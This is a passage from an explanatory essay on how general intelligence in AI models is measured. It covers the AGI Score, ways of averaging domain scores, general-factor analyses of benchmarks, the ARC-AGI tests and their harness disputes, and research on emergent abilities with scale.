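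GPT-4 and GPT-5 score zero on all of these tests. Their parameters stay fixed after training, so when a session ends they lose what the user told them, unless other software saves it. The battery scores their use of world knowledge from training separately, as retrieval.

Developers can work around the problem by putting a large amount of text into the model's input or by letting the model search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" because they use a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. Very long inputs require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and cannot hold everything needed for a job that lasts weeks. They suggest that a better solution might be a small additional set of parameters that keeps changing with experience.

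It is debatable whether testers should switch the tools off. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. The comparison works for the phone number, which most people would write down, but less well for recognising a face or following a correction unprompted, because someone relying on notes would have to know when to look at them.

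The length of the delay also affects the score. Ledger, the imaginary system that forgets every Monday what it learned the week before, could learn a limerick on Tuesday and recite it on Thursday. It would fail only the tests that last a week, so it might get seven or eight of the ten points for memory storage.

### How much the total depends on its design

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. They acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 44 instead of 57.

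Many of the points depend on pass marks. A system gets the 4 points for not inventing facts only if it invents them less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of short factual questions. Visual perception covers five skills, and a system gets 2 points for mastering one and 4 for mastering all five, so mastering a second, third or fourth adds nothing. A model that improves steadily can therefore stay at the same total for a while and then gain several points at once.

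A score of 100 also demands more than the words "well-educated adult" suggest. It requires competition-level geometry, undergraduate probability, and recall of at least 90 per cent of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it describes somebody who has mastered every domain rather than somebody with a degree. Suppose 80 per cent of educated adults could pass any one domain. If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share who could pass them all would be

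$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 per cent. Human abilities are related, so the true share would be higher, but nobody can say how much higher without giving people the same tasks.

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, as described in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), divides general intelligence into ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system unpublished questions, give the same kind of test to a representative sample of people, and report where the system falls in the human range. Existing tests were weak for five of the ten abilities, so DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones. As of March, therefore, testers could not yet profile any model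 well across all ten.

DeepMind's list and the AGI Score differ in what they count as an ability. DeepMind's list has no separate entry for speed or mathematics, but it has one for social cognition. In the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues include understanding what other people believe as part of reasoning and give it 2 points out of 100. A model that was poor at social cognition and excellent at mathematics would therefore look much better on the AGI Score than on DeepMind's list.

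### Averages that penalise gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead, since a system might score 90 per cent overall while scoring zero on memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would rather change how the scores are combined. In an ordinary average, ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, much as a machine's weakest part limits the whole machine.

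Fourati uses the generalised mean. If a system's scores in $n$ domains are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. As $p$ falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

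Take a system that scores 90 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth:

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{9 \times 90 + 5}{10} = 81.5$$

$$\text{geometric} = \left(90^9 \times 5\right)^{1/10} \approx 67$$

$$\text{harmonic} = \frac{10}{\frac{9}{90} + \frac{1}{5}} \approx 33$$

If its engineers add ten points to one domain, the arithmetic mean rises to 82.5 whichever domain they choose. The harmonic mean rises to 60 if they improve the weak domain, but hardly changes if they raise a strong domain from 90 to 100.

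To avoid picking one value of $p$, Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values from −1 to 1. The table applies this method to the domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It lists GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58, one point above the 57 that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27 | 58 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0 | 16 |
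| $p = -0.5$ | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over $p$ from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's scores of 16 and 24 depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5's zero for memory storage counted as one point out of 100 instead, its geometric mean would be about 39 and its overall average about 36. No memory test in the battery is precise enough to justify one value over the other.

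Fourati supports the score of 24 by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. GPT-4's score of 7 is likewise close to the 6 per cent it scored on a hard collection of language tasks. But each match is on a different benchmark, and there is no particular reason why the percentage of puzzles solved should equal an average over ten mental abilities.

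Fourati also applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scores highest, with a harmonic mean of 67, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72. GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58 but a harmonic mean of only about 11. Much of that drop comes from one benchmark of very hard contest mathematics, on which it scored 1 per cent. Without that benchmark, its harmonic mean would be about 28. Nearly all adults would also fail those problems, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the test more than a missing ability.

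Even with human-level tests, the penalty makes sense only for abilities that general intelligence needs. A blind person could score at most 90 on the AGI Score and would have a harmonic mean near zero, yet blind people obviously have general intelligence. Fourati's formula treats a gap in vision the same as a gap in memory storage, although the case for a heavy penalty is much stronger for memory storage, because a system without it cannot learn a job.

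The harmonic mean can also jump suddenly. Fourati considers a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and the same as GPT-5 in everything else. On the published domain scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60. The harmonic mean would rise from almost zero to 49, mostly because of how it is calculated rather than how much the machine improved.

### The general factor in people

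A battery can measure ten abilities separately without explaining why they might be correlated, as they are in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed positive correlations among scores on very different mental tests and proposed that a single general ability, $g$, underlay them all.

Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for a table of correlations. In a closely related method, principal component analysis, a computer puts all the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first component. Its share of the total variation indicates how well one number can summarise the whole battery. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the share is

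$$\frac{1 + (K - 1)\,r}{K}$$

The first component accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in five uncorrelated tests, and 60 per cent in five tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5. For human tests, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer. Different batteries also rank people in nearly the same order on $g$, and $g$ predicts school results, job performance and health.

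None of this proves that the brain contains a general faculty. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise from overlap alone. If there are 100 small, unrelated mental skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random, any two tests will share about 36 skills and correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, although no skill is general. A later theory holds that abilities help one another grow, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric $g$, the statistical pattern, from psychological $g$, a real capacity that would cause it. The pattern is well established in people, but its cause is still disputed.

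### A general factor among models

Researchers can run the same analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues did this in 2023 with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors rather than one, and identified them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer's summary, a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence, because it resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge and skill. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

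Krakauer's own study collects scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58 per cent of the possible scores are missing. Only 19 models have results on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among those 19, the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than in people.

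Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since early 2024. On the same five benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 per cent among those released over the next six months. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from simply building larger models to using different designs, reasoning methods and tools.

The evidence for this decline is weak. Each period has only seven models. Krakauer says the periods are too short for general progress over time to explain the difference, but the first lasted thirteen months, and scores in competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year. A longer period puts weaker early models alongside stronger late ones, which raises the correlations. By 2024, some benchmarks were also becoming too easy to distinguish well between the best models. For models released after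 September 2024, the share drops to 64 per cent, but that figure is based on four models and four benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

The negative correlations that Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between abilities are, on average, about what his method would produce without any trade-offs. He subtracts the first component from the models' scores and correlates what is left, and seven of the ten correlations are negative. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero, and if one is positive, others have to be negative. Without trade-offs, the correlations between these remainders would average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. School arithmetic and advanced science have the most negative correlation, at −0.80, yet their scores still correlate at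 +0.47 when he removes only the effect of release date.

### Release date and computing power

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. A factor analysis of the whole group would therefore find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people only with others of their own age. Models need a similar correction, since a large model from 2025 will beat a small one from 2023 at almost everything.

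To correct for release date, Krakauer fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeps only how far each model scores above or below the line. Date alone accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. The remaining differences still correlate positively for every pair of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variation falls only from 90 to 77 per cent. So the improvement in models over time does not fully explain the factor.

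The general factor might still reflect larger models being better. Anthropic released Claude 3 in three sizes, Opus (large), Sonnet (medium) and Haiku (small), within days of one another. A correction for release date barely distinguishes between them, so any advantage Opus gets from its size remains in the data and looks like general ability. Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models and does not correct for size or for training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one of them by Ilić and Gignac, that found a close relation between models' capabilities and the compute used in pre-training.

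A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let two benchmarks have a correlation of $r$ with each other, and let each have a correlation of $c$ with compute. The correlation that remains among models trained with equal compute is

$$\frac{r - c^2}{1 - c^2}$$

The average correlation across eight of Krakauer's benchmarks is 0.82. If $c$ were 0.7, a correlation of 0.65 would remain, and with it most of the general factor. If $c$ were 0.9, only 0.05 would remain, and the factor would almost disappear. To estimate $c$, researchers would need a large set of models of known compute, ideally including several trained with the same amount of compute but on different data or with different designs.

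Even if compute fully explained why benchmark scores correlate, it would be unclear whether more compute builds a shared capacity that helps with every benchmark or improves thousands of separate skills at once, as in Thomson's theory. Correlations between scores cannot distinguish these possibilities, so researchers would have to look inside the models, or train a model on one skill and see which others improve.

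### What a common factor can and cannot establish

Krakauer thinks the claim that a model is approaching AGI should be a claim about how benchmark results correlate, with one component coming to account for performance on all of them. This confuses a property of a group with a property of one of its members. The first component describes how the models in a group differ from one another. A group of very poor models can have a strong first component if some are slightly better than others at everything. If every model could do every task perfectly, all of them would be general, but there would be no first component because their scores would not differ.

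Dhar and colleagues propose dropping the idea of a hidden trait. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to make a robot that does well at all three sports. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three, which may not exist. Only the first approach avoids assuming that the important tasks are fixed or that one trait explains success, so Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring breadth of performance directly.

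That is good advice for anyone deciding whether a machine is general. But a common factor can be useful even if it isn't a faculty. If results on different tests correlate, a tester can use a few of them to predict the others.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, makes use of this regularity. It combines many benchmarks, although few models have taken all of them. Each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

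$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark. However, the formula assumes one dimension of capability, so it gives every model a single number whether or not the model's abilities go together. A model that was very good at programming and very bad with images would get a number in between. A rising index is therefore evidence of progress on its benchmarks, but not of a general faculty.

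Both methods also miss any ability that all models lack. None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks tests whether a model remembers something days later. If he had added such a test and every model had scored zero, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on the AGI Score's test of this ability, the scores would not have varied or correlated with anything, and he would have had to leave the test out. The first component would still have accounted for 90 per cent of the variation on the original five.

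## Tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks

A language model can do well on an IQ test or a battery of ability tests by drawing on what it learned in training. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system works out tasks it hasn't seen before. They reflect François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Chollet introduced the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests and awards prizes for solving them.

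### A puzzle on a grid

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as arrays of numbers, with one number for each colour. In the following invented puzzle, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 5 for grey. The first pair is

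$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&5&0&0\\0&0&5&0&0\end{bmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{bmatrix}1&1&5&2&2\\0&0&5&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

At least two rules fit. The blue cells might reappear in red on the other side of the grey line in the same order, or as a mirror image. The second pair is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&5&0&0\\0&1&5&0&0\end{bmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{bmatrix}1&0&5&0&2\\0&1&5&2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

If the order stayed the same, the top row's red cell would be in the fourth column. It is in the fifth, so the rule is reflection. The solver then gets a grid in which the grey line is horizontal:

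$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\5&5&5\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;?$$

A solver who had learned only to put red cells on the right would be stuck, but one who had learned to reflect the pattern across the grey line would fill the last two rows with 0 0 2 and 2 0 0.

The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only basic notions such as objects, shapes, and inside and outside. Each has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles should not help with new ones. Solvers have two tries at each grid and must get every cell right. Their score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

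ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version. The foundation tested the second set on more than 400 people without training. Each puzzle was solved by at least two of them, but the average person solved only 60 per cent. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of a test, it means that each task has been solved by some people, and a typical person may still fail many of them.

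### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

A game might show a white square in cell 2 of a ten-cell corridor and an orange square in cell 9, with a white frame around cell 5 and an orange frame around cell 6. The player presses the first key, and the white square moves right to cell 3 while the orange one moves left to cell 8. The second key moves both back. The squares seem to mirror each other, and the matching colours suggest that each belongs in the frame of its own colour. Three more presses of the first key put them there, and a new level appears,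 which confirms the guess.

In the second level, the white square starts inside its frame in cell 4. The orange square starts in cell 9, and its frame is around cell 7. Pressing the first key moves the orange square toward its frame but pushes the white one out of its own. However, the corridor ends at cell 10, and a square pushed against the end stays put while the other keeps moving. If the player presses the second key three times, the white square moves to cell 1 and the orange one only to cell 10. Pressing the first key three times then moves them to cells 4 and 7, inside their frames.

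Playing this game uses all four abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* sets out to test. The player explores by trying the keys, builds a model of how the squares move, chooses a goal without being told one, and plans a route that at first leads away from that goal.

The foundation set up its own game studio to make the real games. Each has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoid letters, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go". They also run programs that press keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that no level after the first can be completed by luck. To check that two games differ enough, they test whether a single program that solves both can be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Most games take people only a few minutes.

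### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

A system gets full marks on ARC-AGI-3 only if it learns the games about as economically as people do. An action is a key press or click that affects the game, while reasoning and the use of tools count for nothing. At launch, as The Decoder explained, the foundation compared a system's actions on each level with those of the second-best of ten human players and squared the ratio:

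$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2$$

Credit for beating the human figure was capped. If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 per cent on that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent.

A low score can therefore mean that a system failed most levels or that it completed them with far more actions than a human needed. Under the launch rule, a model that completed every level with 14 times as many actions as a human would score about 0.5 per cent, and one that used 1.26 times as many would score about 63 per cent. GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 per cent does not by itself establish that it solved fewer than one game in ten, which is how Alberto interpreted it in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Outright failure was still common, and as of late July 2026 models had solved only six of the 25 public games.

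Counting actions measures the experience a system needs inside the game but not its training beforehand, so it captures only part of Chollet's definition. A model that has practised on a million similar games therefore starts with an advantage that the count does not correct for. The foundation reports the cost of computing separately.

### The record of scores

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, although developers had scaled models up enormously in between. Specialised programs did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a model's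 parameters during the test.

The breakthrough for language models on ARC-AGI-1 came at the end of 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering. It scored 75.7 per cent within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public puzzles, and it later released a different version to customers. Several models have scored 98.5 per cent since June 2026.

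On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored about 3 per cent in April 2025. By that December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent, and a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refined its answers had reached 54 per cent (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November. The annual contest is harder in one respect, because entries have to run offline. Its winning score in 2025 was 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this rose to 91.25 per cent in the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won, and three other teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize.

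Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best score at launch, as revised in April, was 0.50 per cent. The table shows later results on the foundation's standard harness and, where available, on harnesses that retain a model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Harness that keeps reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | Not reported |
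| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 38.3, in OpenAI's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

We infer that Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 comes from a run that kept the model's reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness for that score, but its listed scores for GPT-6, Argon and GPT-6.2 match runs of that kind. GPT-6.2 leads ARC Prize's list, but Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness.

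### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both of Astra's scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, for games the foundation had not made public. During a game, a harness sends the model a series of requests, and the model reasons before choosing an action. The standard harness lets the model keep notes of its choice between requests. The other harness, Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier parts of a long game.

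In the corridor game, a model might work out on its twelfth move that the orange square stops at the wall. On the standard harness, if the model leaves this out of its notes, it has to work it out again later and may waste moves. With the adapter, the model still has its earlier reasoning available on the thirteenth move.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. On the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 at the maximum. With the adapter, it barely changed, from 98.4 to 98.6. Astra could evidently do the reasoning, and on the standard harness some of the extra effort probably went into recovering what it had lost. At maximum effort, the standard run also cost more, at $26,098 against $17,332 with the adapter.

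OpenAI had complained about the same problem in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the model with two settings of its programming interface, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off, and the score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it.

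The foundation has good reasons to be wary of custom setups. The Decoder reported that, at launch, a hand-made harness produced scores of 97.1 per cent on one game and 0 on another. People who know a game can build part of its solution into the harness, so the score reflects their intelligence as well as the model's. A common harness also makes companies easier to compare. Argon trailed the first Astra by 13 points on the standard harness but by only about two with the adapter.

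On the other hand, the human players kept their memories, so a model that has to forget its reasoning after each key press and continue from notes is at a disadvantage in the comparison. The standard harness already allows some memory, in the form of notes, so the dispute is over how much memory to allow and who should design it.

Chollet's answer to OpenAI was a sensible compromise. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. By that rule, the adapter score is a fair measure of what Astra can do as a complete system, and the standard score is more useful for comparing it with its rivals. Anyone who cites 99.9 per cent as evidence of AGI, as OpenAI's Greg Brockman nearly did in September, should add that the system includes the memory. That memory is also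 short-lived by human standards, since it lasts through a game, whereas the AGI Score's memory tests measure what a system remembers after two days.

### Practice on similar puzzles

As with IQ puzzles, developers can train a model on the same type of problem even if the test is private. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model generates new ARC-style puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough that few in the private set are unfamiliar to the model.

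The foundation believes that developers trained models in this way on the first two versions, whether deliberately or not. Part of its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC-AGI does. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, though it does not show how much that material raised its score. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) connect this new form of contamination to a broader limit, that the models reason well only about subjects their training covered.

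ARC-AGI-3 may have the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize credited the model's record score to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did very well on a game with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

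A score still has some value after practice, since people also bring experience to these games, often including years of playing video games. But because ARC-AGI-3 scores are not adjusted for practice, a rise from 30 to 81 per cent could come from better learning, more practice, or both. A new set of games that differ sharply from the published ones would help to distinguish these explanations, and *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that benchmark designers make private sets in this way.

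Specialised programs can also score points on these tests without being general, as a short program did on IQ tests in 2003. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. GPT-4o, which could write essays and discuss medicine, scored 5 per cent on the easier first version of ARC-AGI.

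### What the games leave out

According to R&D World, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called Astra's result a step-function change in what leading models can do, but noted that the games are bounded and deterministic. The foundation does not treat the result as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a collection of short games tests only a few of those skills.

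ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a system can learn from unreliable evidence, because its games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one press is enough to learn what a key does in that situation. If the key worked only seven times in ten, a player would need many presses to tell a real effect from chance. A salesperson who changes a pitch and wins the next customer faces the same problem, because the customer might have bought anyway.

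The games also wait for the player. No deadline passes while a model is thinking, and no colleague changes the plan halfway through. Each level has a solution, which the designers have confirmed by testing it on people, and the game announces when the player has found it. A person at work may have to decide whether a problem has a solution at all, or whether a draft is good enough to send. In a test of real tasks from its own offices, Epoch AI found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

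Even so, the games are a demanding test of the skills they cover. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It did this partly by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, and it devised its own shorthand to keep track of the state of play. By September it was no longer reasonable to say, as it had been in March, that leading models could not explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal.

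### New tests and moving goalposts

The leading models needed about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about sixteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. After each success the foundation has moved on to a harder test, and its critics can reasonably ask whether any result would satisfy it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as measuring a "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap a moving target.

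The criticism is partly right, because the designers look for tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so each new test starts with very low scores. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, based on interviews with the foundation's staff, states this purpose in its title. A launch score of 0.5 per cent showed that models lacked something, but it was a poor guide to how long that would remain true.

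Moving the goalposts, however, means changing what counts as success after someone has succeeded. The foundation has barely changed its idea of general intelligence since Chollet's 2019 paper, and it acknowledged that Astra surpassed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. Replacing a test that no longer separates people from machines is like giving a student a new exam after the old questions have leaked. The weak point in the foundation's definition is the word "any" in "any skill a human can", because no finite series of tests can show that a machine meets that condition. The foundation could answer the charge by announcing a stopping rule in advance. For example, it could agree to accept that AGI has arrived, by its definition, when designers who try hard can no longer find tasks that ordinary people learn more easily than machines.

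ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will make the question harder. Faisal reports that it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. Scoring may be difficult because judges of an invention may not know the right answer, as the designers of a grid puzzle do. The human baseline will matter even more. If untrained people can do the tasks, as they could in the first three versions, ARC-AGI-4 will apply the same definition to another human ability. If only unusually inventive people can do them, the foundation will have raised its standard above ordinary human learning, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be fair.

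## Experiments on whether scaling brings sudden change

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose rapidly during 2026, either because the newest models may differ in kind from earlier ones or because steady progress may have reached the range of difficulty the test covers. Since 2022, researchers have tried to distinguish sudden change from steady progress by comparing models of different sizes, or the same model at different stages of training, and looking for the point where an ability appears.

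### A smooth curve for the average

A language model's loss, or prediction error, falls in a regular way as developers scale up. The relation is known as a scaling law. If $C$ is the computing power used in training, the loss is roughly

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of training text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held over a range spanning a factor of more than ten million.

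The exponent $\alpha$ is small, so progress is slow as well as smooth. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of Pythia, a family of public language models, and found an exponent of about 0.083 for parameters, so a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by about 17 per cent. Their estimate leaves out the largest of the seven models, which did not fit the curve.

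A smooth loss curve does not rule out sudden changes in ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. For example, the answers to three-digit addition problems might make up one in every 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) in the test data. If a model abruptly learned to solve these problems and its loss on those tokens dropped from 5 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.00005, too little to see on a graph.

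### Abilities that seemed to appear at a certain size

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work. In a typical example, scores are no better than chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rise steeply. The table gives the smallest scale at which some of these abilities appeared. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

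| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with working written out | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
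| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

The last example shows that a task one model fails at may be within reach of a later one. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at this task, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded without the major changes they had proposed, mainly because it was larger.

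The sizes in the table are specific to the models tested. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do roughly the same arithmetic that GPT-3 did with 13 billion. A later model with 13 billion parameters, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Wei and colleagues expected this and did not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

### How scoring can create a jump

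In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from a model that improves smoothly. If its loss on a token is $L$, it gives the right token a probability of $p = e^{-L}$. When an answer earns credit only if all $n$ of its tokens or steps are right, and mistakes are independent, the expected score is

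$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n}$$

For a problem with 30 steps, the score stays near zero while the model gets much better at each step, and then it shoots up:

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 6 |
| 90% | 4% | 3 |
| 95% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 |

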